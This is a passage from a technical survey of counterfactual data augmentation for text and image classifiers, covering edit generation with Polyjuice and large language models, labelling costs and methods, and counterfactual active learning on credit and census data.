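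Counterfactual edits should be targeted as well as varied. In a pilot study on natural language inference and on spotting duplicate questions, Wu and colleagues found that randomly chosen edits might help no more than the same amount of ordinary data. They suspected that their generator, Polyjuice, was not targeting the changes that mattered for the task. They therefore placed the blanks for Polyjuice to fill on patterns of interest, such as prepositions, so that "His surfboard is beneath him" became "His surfboard is next to him". To keep the selection varied, they repeatedly picked the candidate least like those already picked, comparing the changed words, the edit type and the grammatical structure.

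Variety within an edit type matters too. Wu and colleagues negated hypotheses that a classifier had correctly labelled neutral, meaning the premise neither supports nor contradicts them. Adding "not" or "n't" changed the prediction to contradiction about 43% of the time, while replacing "a" or "the" with "no" did so 93% of the time. An editor who always writes "not" would miss this difference, though some of the changed predictions may have been right.

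In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022), Polyjuice produced 16 candidates for each text. Half could change any part of the text, and half filled in blanks that replaced words about a sensitive attribute. A filter and a ranking then selected one candidate. If none was valid, the process restarted, up to five times. Some results still contained the word "BLANK".

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that eight types of edit do not cover every possible change, and that in some contexts Polyjuice uses negative words slightly more often than positive ones. It also misses complex changes that depend on context. People handle these better, but they may think of changing "great for kids" to "not great for kids" and overlook "great for no one". Wu and colleagues suggest using people and Polyjuice together. Somebody still has to label the new inputs, because the edit type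 does not determine the correct label.

### Rewriting by large language models

A large language model can follow an instruction such as "change the person's gender and nothing else", while making the same edits with templates would take a very long list of them. Matton and colleagues needed such edits for a classifier that tells attorneys from paralegals by their biographies. The training data in their source included 973 female paralegals but only 173 male ones, too few for the mixtures of gender and occupation they wanted. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus change every sign of gender, including pronouns, first names and names inside e-mail addresses. They told it to leave even awkward phrasing alone and allowed it to declare an edit impossible.

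A second model, Claude Sonnet, judged each rewrite, and Claude Opus had one chance to correct each rejected rewrite. The rewrites also had to pass five automatic checks, one of which required the length to be between 0.75 and 1.30 times that of the original. Matton and colleagues put the same number of edited biographies in each class of the training data, which keeps traces of the editing from predicting the label.

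Checking the edits seems to be worth the effort. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) studies classifiers that judge the opinion about one aspect of something, such as a restaurant's service. Classifiers trained on the original data alone scored 62.8% on counterfactual test pairs. Adding edits from a simple prompt raised the score to 68.7%, and adding validated edits raised it to 74.6%. *iFlip* (2026) has a language model improve each edit over several rounds of feedback, but this takes much more computing time.

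Fluent rewriting can produce many different sentences that all change the same features. *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (2026) compared 11 methods of adding text to training data, though these were general augmentation methods rather than counterfactual edits. Within datasets, the uniqueness of the added texts correlated slightly negatively with classifier performance (−0.17). Broader vocabulary correlated positively (0.51), but this correlation fell to 0.11 when all the datasets were pooled. The number of distinct sentences is therefore a poor measure of whether a collection varies enough, and counting the features and edit types that change is closer to what the linear model requires.

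#### Breaking the link between word pairs and labels

The pipeline in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, from December 2025, looks for wording that gives the label away and then writes examples in which it no longer does. It scores each pair of adjacent words in SNLI's hypotheses against each label:

score = log(times the pair occurs with the label) × log(P(label | pair) / P(label))

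Taking the logarithm of the count stops very common words from dominating the ranking. Without the logarithm, the top pair for contradiction is "in the", which precedes that label only 42% of the time. With it, the top pair is "nobody is", which occurs 1,784 times, always with contradiction.

The pipeline collects examples that contain the 20 highest-scoring pairs and has a language model, gpt-5-mini, rewrite each premise so that the label changes while the hypothesis stays the same. For instance, "The boys are outside" follows from a premise about two boys on an outdoor trampoline, but contradicts the rewritten premise, which puts the trampoline inside. The pipeline keeps a rewrite only if two models both approve it.

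This produced 14,631 new training examples. Each hypothesis now appears once with its old label and once with a new one, so the probability of contradiction given "nobody is" falls from 1.00 to 0.50. A classifier that uses only the hypothesis can get at most one example in each pair right. After further training on the new examples, a small network got both right in 81.0% of test pairs, up from 63.5%. The same procedure also generated the test pairs, so the gain does not show that the network handles other kinds of change.

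The design has three weaknesses. One of the two judges is gpt-5-mini, which also wrote the edits and may be too lenient in judging them. The judges also treat anything the premise leaves out as absent from the scene, which suits SNLI's picture captions but not most other text. The prompt suggests changing the subject, the action or the setting. If gpt-5-mini rarely changes anything else, such as numbers, the linear model implies that a classifier may learn to ignore those parts of the premise.

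#### Shortcuts as executable tests

UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, uses edits to find which shortcuts a classifier relies on. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any input. One line checks whether the hypothesis contains a negation word, and another checks whether the hypothesis is more than 1.5 times as long as the premise.

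For MNLI, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172. UNMASK then tested whether each pattern was associated with a label, repeated the test on separate data, and kept the ten best.

GPT-4o next removes each pattern from real examples while trying to preserve the label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a model from a different developer, Qwen3-32B, judges whether the label still holds. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with a record of its earlier attempts. UNMASK counts a pattern as a shortcut if removing it lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than three percentage points and the drop is statistically significant.

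The largest drops, of 11 to 15 points, came from reducing the number of words that the premise and hypothesis shared. The strength of a pattern's link to a label was a poor guide to its effect. The pattern with the strongest link, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, failed the test for both BERT and RoBERTa, although with only 27 usable edits the test could easily have missed a real effect. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits, half from MNLI and half from a collection of online comments, and found that 94 had kept the label and 98 had removed the pattern. Typical errors were small shifts in meaning, such as "never" becoming "rarely".

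When a text contains several patterns, UNMASK normally removes them together, so the measured drop may overstate the effect of each. In the online comments, which BERT classified as toxic or not, removing interjections along with other patterns lowered the probability of "toxic" by 24 points, but removing interjections alone had no statistically significant effect. UNMASK also cannot find shortcuts such as topic or style, because no simple line of code can detect them.

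Ravuru and Srivastava kept the edited texts out of the training data, partly because Joshi and He had warned about narrow edits. They instead used the tests to sort real examples into balanced groups for training. A developer who wants to train on edits could still use UNMASK's list to decide which features to vary.

### When the editor guesses the context

Even a careful editor can leave gaps by assuming the most likely reading of a text. In *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022) study edits that change a spurious feature but keep the label. These edits are meant to make the classifier invariant, so that its output no longer depends on that feature. They prove that the edits can fail if the editor always guesses the most likely context.

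Their proof uses a small numerical example in which an input X equals Z + 2U. The spurious feature Z is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the hidden background U is −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. X can therefore be −3, −1, 1 or 3. An editor who sees X = 1 cannot tell whether Z is −1 and U is 1, or Z is 1 and U is 0. The first case is twice as likely, so the editor assumes it, changes Z to 1 and gets X = 3. By the same reasoning, −1 becomes −3. Editing 3 and −3 gives back 1 and −1.

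These edits teach the classifier to treat 1 like 3 and −1 like −3, but no edit connects a positive value to a negative one. A classifier that outputs the sign of X therefore gives the same answer before and after every edit. But for the 20% of inputs where U is 0, changing Z switches X between 1 and −1, which reverses the classifier's answer. An editor who considered both contexts would also have changed 1 to −1, and the classifier would have had to treat all four values alike.

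Mouli and colleagues also describe a classifier that predicts whether a product review is helpful. The prediction should not depend on whether the reviewer likes the product. In their example, a positive review can come from a sincere reviewer who likes the product or a sarcastic one who dislikes it. Because most reviewers are sincere, the editor takes the review at face value and rewrites it in a negative tone. But if the sarcastic reviewer had liked the product, the review would have been neutral. The editor never writes that version, so the classifier can treat neutral reviews differently from positive and negative ones. This happens only if the training data contain no neutral reviews, because an editor who started from a neutral review would rewrite it as a positive one, and the classifier would learn to treat the two alike.

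The theorem shows that guessing can fail, but not how often it fails in real collections. The remedy is for the editor to work from several plausible contexts, either by listing all the likely ones or by sampling them according to their probability. For the review, the editor would write one version assuming the writer is sincere and another assuming the writer is sarcastic.

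## Getting labels and what they cost

Counterfactual inputs made by a program still need labels, which the developer can get from people, an experiment or another model. A label can cost anywhere from less than a cent to the amount a lender loses on a bad loan. The cheapest methods can leave a classifier less accurate than if the developer hadn't used the inputs at all.

### What people cost

Kaushik and colleagues hired their editors through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They paid $0.65 for each revision and $0.15 for checking someone else's. In pilot tests, workers spent about five minutes revising a film review and about four revising a sentence for natural language inference, so the pay for reviews came to $7.80 an hour. The workers received $10,778.14 in all, and the study produced 2,440 revised reviews and 9,064 revised sentence pairs, so each usable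 input cost about $0.94.

Duplicate revisions and checks account for the difference between $0.65 and $0.94. Two workers revised each review, and the researchers kept one of the two versions at random. For inference, three further workers checked each edited pair. The researchers accepted unanimous verdicts, decided the other cases themselves, and discarded about 9% of the data. If each checker were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the three would disagree on about 14% of pairs, or roughly 1,400 of the 10,000 edits collected. The researchers also spent four weeks reading every revised review, and the total excludes the value of their own time.

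The unused second versions might have been worth keeping. Kaushik and colleagues found that the places where the two workers changed each review overlapped by only 25.5%. The overlap was 41.6% for the shortest reviews and 16.2% for the longest. A classifier learns more from varied edits, so a developer who has paid for two different revisions of a text has good reason to train on both.

*Counterfactual Active Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported much shorter times for tweets. Three volunteers, paid $30 an hour, each labelled 50 tweets as positive, neutral or negative, then rewrote each one to fit each of the other two labels. For another 50 tweets, they wrote both edits immediately after labelling the original.

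| Volunteer | Labelling a tweet | Writing an edit | Doing both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 s | 36 s | 29 s |
| 2 | 92 s | 66 s | 50 s |
| 3 | 36 s | 42 s | 53 s |
| Reported average | 54 s | 48 s | 44 s |

Deng and colleagues describe the last column as the time for an original and its edit together. That would make labelling and editing a tweet faster than labelling it alone, so the column more likely gives the average time per text. They conclude that writing an edit takes less time than labelling an original, but this was true of only one volunteer. The other two averaged 36 seconds for a label and 39 for an edit.

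An edit took 48 seconds in this study and five minutes in the other, partly because tweets are short, while some of the film reviews ran to more than 300 words. The volunteers had also already read and labelled each tweet, whereas the crowd workers started with an unfamiliar text. Labelling was unusually slow, because an algorithm had picked tweets on which a classifier's predictions fluctuated, and the volunteers found it hard to tell positive tweets from neutral ones. The prices differ less than the times. At $30 an hour, 48 seconds cost $0.40, compared with $0.65 for five minutes of a crowd worker's time.

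### When an edit is worth buying

A developer with a fixed budget can buy edits or new ordinary examples. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, give a formula for the trade-off. They worked with yes/no questions about a passage and arranged them in groups, each made up of one seed example and its edits. If a new question costs 1 unit and an edit costs r units, then

b = (1 + (c − 1)r) · C

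where b is the budget, c is the number of questions in a group and C is the number of groups. The part in brackets is the price of one group, which contains one new question and c − 1 edits. The total number of questions is c · C. The table works this out for a budget of 1,500 and groups of four.

| Price of an edit (r) | Price of a group | Groups | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 1,154 | 4,615 |
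| 1/3 | 2 | 750 | 3,000 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 536 | 2,143 |
| 1 | 4 | 375 | 1,500 |

Without edits, the same budget buys 1,500 questions whatever r is. At r = 1/3, edits double that number, but only 750 of the 3,000 questions are new. Larger groups would raise the total further, but never above b/r, which is 4,500 here. Khashabi and colleagues warn that as one question is edited more times, the edits eventually become too similar to be informative.

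They trained RoBERTa on collections of both kinds and found that edits were the better buy when r was at most about 0.6. At that price, the classifier trained with edits did better on questions that experts had edited and on questions from another dataset, and about as well on ordinary test questions. At r = 1, the two were roughly equivalent.

Khashabi and colleagues put their own r, the price of an edited question divided by that of a new one, at 0.33. They paid $0.20 for each edited question, and each edit could add or remove at most four words. They did not pay for new questions at the $0.60 used in the ratio, which is their guess at a typical price.

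Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, expected a similar saving but did not find one. Their 19 professional annotators read a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one for each label, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by editing a sentence already in the text box. Both methods took three to four minutes per premise, or a little over a minute per example. Understanding the premise and thinking of a suitable hypothesis probably takes much longer than typing it. The task differs somewhat from editing a labelled example, because the annotators edited a premise, or a sentence resembling it, into a hypothesis. Editing did, however, largely remove the link between negation words and contradiction.

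The times from Bowman and colleagues imply an r of about 1. In the tweet study, r is 48/54, or 0.89, and rises to about 1.1 if the second volunteer is excluded. All three values are above 0.6, so the saving that Khashabi and colleagues assumed may not be typical.

Edits look even more expensive when the developer already has plenty of unlabelled text and would otherwise pay only for labels. Suppose three checkers label each ordinary text at $0.15 apiece, for a total of $0.45. An edit costs $0.65 to write and $0.45 to check, so r is about 2.4. A budget that would label 1,500 ordinary texts buys only about 870 texts in groups of two.

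The threshold of 0.6 applies only where more ordinary data would also improve the classifier on the inputs that matter. In the credit example, one labelled young high earner could distinguish the income rule from the age rule, which no number of ordinary applicants could do. An edit that supplies such an example can be worth buying at almost any value of r.

### Labels that need an experiment

Anyone who can read a film review can label an edited one, because the label records how readers understand the text. A label such as "repay" instead depends on what the borrower did. If no young high earner has ever borrowed from the lender, even a large group of annotators can't tell whether such people repay.

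The same difficulty arises with medical treatments and other decisions. *Active Learning for Decision-Making from Imbalanced Observational Data* (2019) considers records that contain each person's outcome under the action taken but not under the alternative. Its algorithm chooses which missing outcomes to obtain, assuming they can be obtained. A lender could obtain them only by finding real young high earners and lending to them. Suppose it lends each of them $5,000, a fifth of them default, and a default loses half the money. Each label then costs $500 on average before interest, and arrives only after the loan has ended.

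Sen and colleagues avoided this cost in their experiments by using a synthetic labeller, a model trained on a full dataset, to correct a second model trained on part of it. The labeller could label any input instantly, and its labels counted as correct by definition. The results therefore show what happens when good labels are available, but not whether a lender could get them.

Their algorithm requires the "intended label", which need not be a prediction about repayment. A lender whose policy is to ignore age can give a counterfactual application the same decision as its seed example whenever only the age has changed. This costs nothing and needs no experiment, but the resulting label records how the lender wants to treat applicants and gives no evidence about whether they will repay.

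Labels can also come from an experienced underwriter's guesses, which are a compromise between applying a policy and running an experiment. By Theorem 2, a classifier that closely matches the underwriter on ordinary and redrawn applications will give age about as much influence as the underwriter does, even if the underwriter's use of age is unjustified. The classifier learns a labeller's consistent mistakes, while random ones tend to cancel out over many examples.

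Labellers should also be able to decline to label an input. Khashabi and colleagues let their checkers say that the passage did not settle a question, and removed the question when most checkers said this. An underwriter could likewise decline to label applications too unusual to judge. Forcing an answer would produce a guess that looks as reliable as the other training labels.

### Copying the old label or trusting the classifier

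The cheapest way to label edits is to give each one the same label as its seed example, but this is safe only when the edit cannot affect the correct label.

Another rule is to label the edited input with the current classifier, but the developer is making counterfactual inputs because the classifier may be wrong about them. If it has learned to label any review containing "great" as positive, it will also label "This movie is supposed to be great" as positive, and training on that label will reinforce the mistake.

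Balashankar and colleagues tested both rules, but their version of the copying rule reversed the label when the edit added or removed a negation. They also tested a combination of the two, which multiplies the classifier's probability for each label on the original by its probability for the same label on the edit, and picks the label with the larger product. With this method, a confident prediction for the original can outweigh strong evidence that the edit changed the label. Suppose the classifier gives the original a 95% probability of being positive and the edit only 10%. The product is 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 for "positive" and 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 for "negative", so the edit is labeled "positive" even though the classifier is 90% sure that it is negative.

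### Comparing the edit with the original

Balashankar and colleagues propose a separate labelling model, called a pairwise classifier, that predicts the label of an edited text from the original text, its label and the edit. The model only has to learn which changes reverse a label, rather than learn the whole task from a few examples. For instance, it could learn that inserting "supposed to be" before a compliment usually turns it into a criticism. One version also receives the current classifier's predictions for both texts, so that it can learn when those predictions are wrong.

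The main experiment used film-review sentences that Polyjuice had edited. People had labelled 2,000 of these edits, and the researchers set half aside for testing. They trained the pairwise classifier on 100 human labels from the other half, and it then labelled the remaining 900 edits. They trained the sentiment classifier further on all 1,000. A second experiment did the same for pairs of questions that might be duplicates.

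The table gives the sentiment classifier's error rates on the test edits after training with each set of labels. The last row is a simple average over the edit types.

| Edit type | No edits | 100 human labels | Plus 900 copied labels | Plus 900 labels from the current classifier | Plus 900 pairwise labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 19.1% | 4.5% | 14.6% | 13.0% | 2.2% |
| Quantifier | 18.1% | 3.5% | 4.8% | 4.2% | 1.8% |
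| Lexical | 21.4% | 6.3% | 4.3% | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| Resemantic | 20.7% | 2.6% | 3.1% | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| Insert | 17.5% | 7.2% | 7.7% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| Delete | 21.0% | 5.3% | 7.8% | 12.5% | 1.8% |
| Restructure | 18.3% | 5.8% | 6.5% | 3.7% | 2.0% |
| Shuffle | 17.4% | 4.8% | 9.2% | 9.0% | 2.1% |
| Average | 19.2% | 5.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% | 1.9% |

Most of the improvement came from the first 100 human labels, which cut the average error from 19.2% to 5.0%. Adding 900 edits with copied labels raised the error to 7.3%. The damage was greatest for negation, even though the copying rule reversed the label there. A negation can fall on a part of the sentence that expresses no opinion, in which case the label should stay the same.

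The pairwise classifier reduced the error to 1.9%, which Balashankar and colleagues describe as comparable to having people label all 1,000 edits. Training it on more human labels made little further difference. It also worked on unfamiliar types of edit. When the researchers withheld one of the eight types at a time from its training, the sentiment classifier's error on that type averaged 2.0%. The average rose to 9.4% when they withheld the type from the sentiment classifier as well, so good labels for the other seven types did not make up for the missing examples.

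Better labels explain only part of the drop to 1.9%, because the full system also generated new edits that the model was uncertain about. Versions without that step averaged 3.8% when an edit type was withheld from the labeller. Balashankar and colleagues did not check how many of the 900 labels were right, so the evidence for label quality is indirect. They also studied only English texts with two possible labels, and left out edits on which people often disagree. The pairwise classifier might do worse on natural language inference, where an edit can change a contradiction to either of two other labels.

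The saving is modest in a study of this size. At Kaushik and colleagues' rate of $0.45 for three checks per edit, labelling 100 edits instead of all 1,000 would cost $45 instead of $450. A developer might well spend more than the $405 saved on building the pairwise classifier. Human labels for 100,000 edits would cost $45,000, which makes the case for automating them much stronger.

### Language models as labellers

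A large language model can label an edit without any training examples. *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025) cites a study in which GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, labelled ordinary text for about a twentieth of the price of hired annotators and was more accurate on four of five types of task. If a human check costs $0.15, labelling 10,000 edits once at that ratio would cost about $75, compared with $4,500 for three human checks of each. Accuracy on edited text is therefore a bigger concern than price.

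*Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) measured how well 15 judge models recognise edits that change a label. Five language models rewrote news articles, film-review sentences and inference pairs to make a different label apply. The judge models then classified the results, and 90 native English speakers labelled a sample of 45 edits from each collection. Even the best judge model's estimate of the share of edits that changed the label differed from the human estimate by about 23 percentage points on average.

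The errors went in both directions. People judged that every sampled inference edit had changed the label, while the models' rates ranged from 38% to 86%. On film reviews, people judged that between 42% and 73% of the edits had changed the label, and the models' rates were usually higher. (Wang and colleagues describe the differences with the opposite sign, but that would put some of the models' rates above 100%.) The human judgments are also open to doubt, because agreement between the annotators was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This makes a rate of exactly 100% for every collection of inference edits surprising.

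These figures compare overall rates, which can hide disagreement about individual edits. A model and a group of people can each mark 60 of 100 edits as changing the label and still disagree about as many as 80 of them. A developer who wants to train on a model's labels should compare them with human labels one by one.

The best judges tended to be unrelated to the model that wrote the edits and had not been specially trained on the dataset. Models trained on the dataset were usually the most accurate on ordinary examples but often agreed poorly with people about the edits. A judge's accuracy on ordinary examples, like a classifier's, is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour on counterfactual inputs. Wang and colleagues conclude that fully automatic labelling is inadequate. All their judges were open models from early 2025 or before, well behind the best available in late 2026, so the gap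 between automatic and human labelling may have narrowed since.

The judging model in Ravuru and Srivastava's pipeline did better, with 94 of 100 reviewed acceptances correct, but it had the easier task of confirming that an edit preserved the label. Five of the six errors were among the 50 inference pairs, so 90% of those acceptances were correct. With a sample of 50, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. The review covered only accepted edits, so it didn't measure how many good edits the model rejected.

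A sensible compromise is to have a model label everything and pay people to check a random sample. Checking 400 edits at $0.45 each costs $180. If the model is right 90% of the time, a sample of that size measures its accuracy to within about three percentage points. Sampling each edit type separately is worthwhile because Balashankar and colleagues' results show that the same labelling rule can be adequate for changed quantities but very poor for negations.

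### Judging whether an image edit changed the cause

For images, a labeller can answer the simpler question of whether each edit changed the thing that determines the label or something else. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) built a training method called counterfactual knowledge distillation around this question in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Researchers use the name for classifiers that get the right answers from the wrong features.

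The method starts with a trained classifier, the student, and repeats the following steps:

1. An image generator alters a training picture until the student changes its prediction.
2. A teacher compares the two pictures and decides whether the alteration changed the feature that truly determines the label.
3. If it did not, the altered picture joins the training data with its original label.
4. The student trains again on the enlarged data.

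Suppose a student has learned to recognise blond hair partly by gender, because its training data contain few blond men. When the generator edits a picture of a blond woman so that the student labels it "not blond", the result may be a picture of a blond man. The teacher still labels this picture "blond", and it joins the training data with that label. This adds another blond man to the data without anyone having to suspect in advance that gender was the problem.

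The 2025 paper is inconsistent about edits that change the true cause. Its text describes adding them to the training data with the new label, but its written-out algorithm adds only edits that leave the cause unchanged. The two later papers on the method discard edits that change the cause, so the student learns which changes to ignore but gets no new examples of the changes that matter.

Bender and colleagues tested the method on five image datasets. The table gives accuracy averaged equally over four groups, the two classes with and without the misleading feature. In the first four rows, the student had 1,000 images, and the misleading feature predicted the label almost perfectly.

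| Task | Misleading feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 51.1% | 94.5% |
| Smiling faces | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7% | 79.1% |
| Tumour tissue | Hospital | 55.3% | 78.7% |
| Stage of ovarian follicles | Follicle size | 65.9% | 83.9% |

Bender and colleagues' method beat all the alternatives except on tumour tissue, where one alternative reached 81.3%. The alternatives had perfect information about which images contained the misleading feature. Bender and colleagues' method had a different advantage, because in most experiments the teacher was a classifier trained on data from which the researchers had removed the misleading correlation. Developers with such data could train their own classifier on them directly. The table is therefore best read as showing how much an almost ideal teacher can achieve.

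The researchers tried a human teacher only on the squares, with a weaker correlation. The human's judgements helped, though less than the artificial teacher's. A third kind of teacher, which was given the location of the true cause in the image and checked whether the edit fell there, also worked. When the researchers replaced the teacher with random decisions, the student's accuracy fell to chance, so the extra images are useless or harmful without good judgements about them.

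The teacher's decisions can also help determine when to stop training. Ordinary validation data may contain the same misleading correlation as the training data, so accuracy on them is a poor guide. Bender and colleagues instead measure the share of altered validation images in which the teacher finds that the true cause has changed. A high share means that the student changes its prediction for the right reason. Each round of this check takes more of the teacher's time, and Bender and colleagues consider a human teacher impractical for thousands of images.

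#### Labelling a direction instead of an image

Two papers from 2026 reduce the number of decisions. In *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, Bender and Morik (2026) use a large pretrained image model that represents each picture as a list of numbers. They split this representation into directions, ideally one for each visual property, such as hair colour or face shape. To edit a picture, they move its representation along one direction and turn the result back into an image. Their generator made about 12 edited faces a second, while the earlier generator took about 50 seconds for each.

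All edits along one direction are supposed to change the same property, so the teacher can look at a collage of examples and label the direction once. With Q directions, M classifiers to correct and J edits per direction for each classifier, the teacher makes Q decisions instead of Q · M · J. For 20 directions, three classifiers and 50 edits, that is 20 decisions instead of 3,000. But one wrong decision mislabels 150 images. A direction that changes both hair colour and gender has no single correct label, and the teacher must notice this from the collage.

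*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, a follow-up by Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), lets the teacher reject a direction whose images look unrealistic. It also ranks directions by how often they change a given classifier's decision, so the teacher can start with the most important ones. In one test, a classifier that distinguished freight cars from passenger cars relied on a view down a receding railway track. The first author acted as the teacher and marked this direction as irrelevant to the label. Further training raised accuracy across groups from 96.4% to 97.2%, removing about a fifth of the remaining errors. But most of the correction experiments still used an artificial teacher that judged every edit separately, so they provide little evidence of how accurately people label whole directions.

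### Training on labels that look wrong

In *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025) reduced reliance on a shortcut without new human labels. They first trained an ordinary classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using photographs in which waterbirds usually appear over water and landbirds over land. For each photograph, they picked a target label at random and made a small change that pushed the classifier towards that label. They then trained a new classifier on the altered photographs with the target labels, which most people would call wrong, and tested it on unaltered photographs with the true labels.

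A photograph of a waterbird could thus carry the label "landbird" while still looking like a waterbird to a person. The procedure can work because the random draw removes any link between the label and the original picture. Neither the bird nor the background predicts the target label any more, so the new classifier has to learn from the small changes. Those changes contain features that the first classifier associated with the target. (The formal definition requires the target to differ from the true label. With two classes, that would leave only one choice and reverse the link instead of removing it, so the random draw must sometimes return the true label.)

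Earlier researchers had shown that classifiers can learn in this way from adversarial changes, which are often too small to see. Sadiku and colleagues instead looked for changes that affected few pixels and made the picture more typical of the target class. To find them, they minimised the sum of four terms: the squared size of the change, the classifier's error on the target label, a penalty for looking unlike the target class, and the number of altered pixels.

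On the bird photographs, where the groups included rare waterbirds on land, accuracy on the worst-performing group was 76.1%, compared with 65.0% after ordinary training and between 56.6% and 63.0% with adversarial changes. Overall accuracy fell from 87.6% to 86.5%. On a second collection, of big dogs outdoors and small dogs indoors, overall accuracy fell from 83.1% to 81.8%, and Sadiku and colleagues do not claim an improvement over ordinary training for the worst group.

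Counterfactual knowledge distillation would give many of the same images their original label, because it uses the labels for a different purpose. Bender and colleagues add altered images to ordinary ones so that the student learns to ignore the alteration, whereas Sadiku and colleagues train a new classifier on altered images alone so that it learns from the alteration. In an ordinary training set, Sadiku and colleagues' labels would mark some waterbirds as landbirds.

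It is also unclear why the second classifier should rely less on the background than the first, since it learned only from features the first supplied. Sadiku and colleagues suggest that plausible changes affect the bird more than the scenery, and support this with maps of the image regions that influence each classifier. They leave a theoretical explanation to future work. The method takes little enough effort to be worth trying, but it clearly improved on ordinary training on only one dataset, so it is not yet a substitute for labels that somebody has checked.

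## Choosing which feature to vary

A lender whose records have 19 features could vary any of them, but every altered application needs a label. Sen and colleagues let an auditor choose the feature. Their method, counterfactual active learning, shows the auditor how strongly each feature influences the classifier, then obtains labels for inputs with new values for the chosen feature.

### The algorithm

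The developer supplies labelled training data and decides on a number k of labels to buy in each round. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the data.
2. Compute every feature's influence on the classifier.
3. Show the influences to the auditor, who picks one feature.
4. Draw k rows at random and redraw the chosen feature in each.
5. Get the intended label for each of the k new inputs from the labeller.
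6. Add the new inputs to the training data and train again.
7. Go back to step 2, unless a set number of rounds has passed or the influences have stopped changing much.

Sen and colleagues imagine the auditor as an expert who knows what causes the outcome, or which grounds for a decision are ethically acceptable. The auditor can object to an influence that looks too low or too high. The number k works like a learning rate. A large k changes the classifier more in each round but gives the auditor fewer chances to adjust.

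As written, the algorithm draws each round's seed examples from the enlarged dataset. It can therefore redraw an applicant's age in one round and income in the next, creating combinations that no single redraw could produce. But step 2 then measures influence partly on invented applicants, so the developer should keep a copy of the original data for that step.

### One round on the credit table

Suppose the lender has records of 1,000 applicants, half of them young low earners who defaulted and half old high earners who repaid. Training happens to return the age rule, so age has an influence of 1/2 and income has none. The auditor objects to the use of age and chooses it as the feature to vary. With k = 200, redrawing age produces about 50 applications for each of the four combinations of age and income, including the two that were missing from the records.

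The table shows how many mistakes each rule makes on the enlarged data, depending on how the labeller labels the 100 applications in the formerly empty cells. Before this round, none of the four rules made any mistakes.

| Rule | If income decides repayment | If age decides repayment | If only old high earners repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve high incomes | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Approve the old | 100 | 0 | 50 |
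| Approve if old and well paid | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Approve if old or well paid | 50 | 50 | 100 |

If income determines repayment, retraining replaces the age rule with the income rule, and the influence of age falls to 0. A second round changes nothing, so the algorithm stops. The classifier keeps the age rule if age determines repayment, and the auditor learns that age predicts repayment, though the law may still forbid using it.

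The lender could have used fewer than 200 labels. When labels are always right, one from each empty cell is enough to tell the four rules apart. Redrawing one application at a time reaches both cells after six attempts on average. Half of the redraws leave the application unchanged, and the lender can discard these before paying for labels.

The auditor's choice of feature made no difference here, because redrawing income would have filled the same two cells. The choice matters when the records have more columns. If they also gave the weekday of each application, and weekday were unrelated to age or income, redrawing weekday would never produce a young high earner.

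### The experiment

Sen and colleagues tested the algorithm on three datasets. The adult dataset contains census records, and the task is to predict a person's income from 13 features such as age and marital status. The arrests dataset comes from a US survey of young people and uses six features, such as drug and alcohol use, to predict whether someone has ever been arrested. The third dataset contains Lending Club loans and uses 19 financial features to predict whether the lender wrote off the loan.

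For each dataset, they trained one model on all the data to act as the labeller. They then deleted a region of the data and trained a second model on part of what remained. They picked the region using a short decision tree fitted to random labels, which divides the data arbitrarily. The deletion imitates biased data collection. It creates correlations that the full data lack and moves the second model's influences away from the labeller's.

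The second model then received 200 new labels a round for 20 rounds, or 4,000 in all. Sen and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the examples to label. In the guided method, they redrew the feature whose influence on the model differed most from its influence on the labeller. In the random method, they redrew a feature picked at random. In the third, they used ordinary examples from the biased data. They averaged the results over 50 runs and plotted them as curves.

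With logistic regression, the guided and random choices both brought the influences close to the labeller's, but the random choice was slower. Adding ordinary data with just as many labels had no significant effect on the influences. Training on counterfactual inputs raised accuracy on held-out examples from the full data without reducing it on those from the biased data. The guided choice was the fastest on all three measures, except on the arrests data, where random choice did about as well. For decision trees and random forests, Sen and colleagues report only the influences, which also moved towards the labeller's.

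The gain on the full data is encouraging because the deleted region consists of real people. But the labeller had been trained on data from those people, and its answers passed some of that information to the second model. Ordinary examples from outside the region could not have supplied it. A lender can expect a similar gain only if its labeller already has some information about the kinds of applicants missing from its records.

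### How random choice fared

Random choice spreads the labels over all the features, so it should perform worst when there are many features. The table gives this calculation for 20 rounds of 200 labels.

| Dataset | Features | Average labels per feature | Chance that a given feature never comes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests | 6 | 667 | 3% |
| Adult | 13 | 308 | 20% |
| Lending Club | 19 | 211 | 34% |

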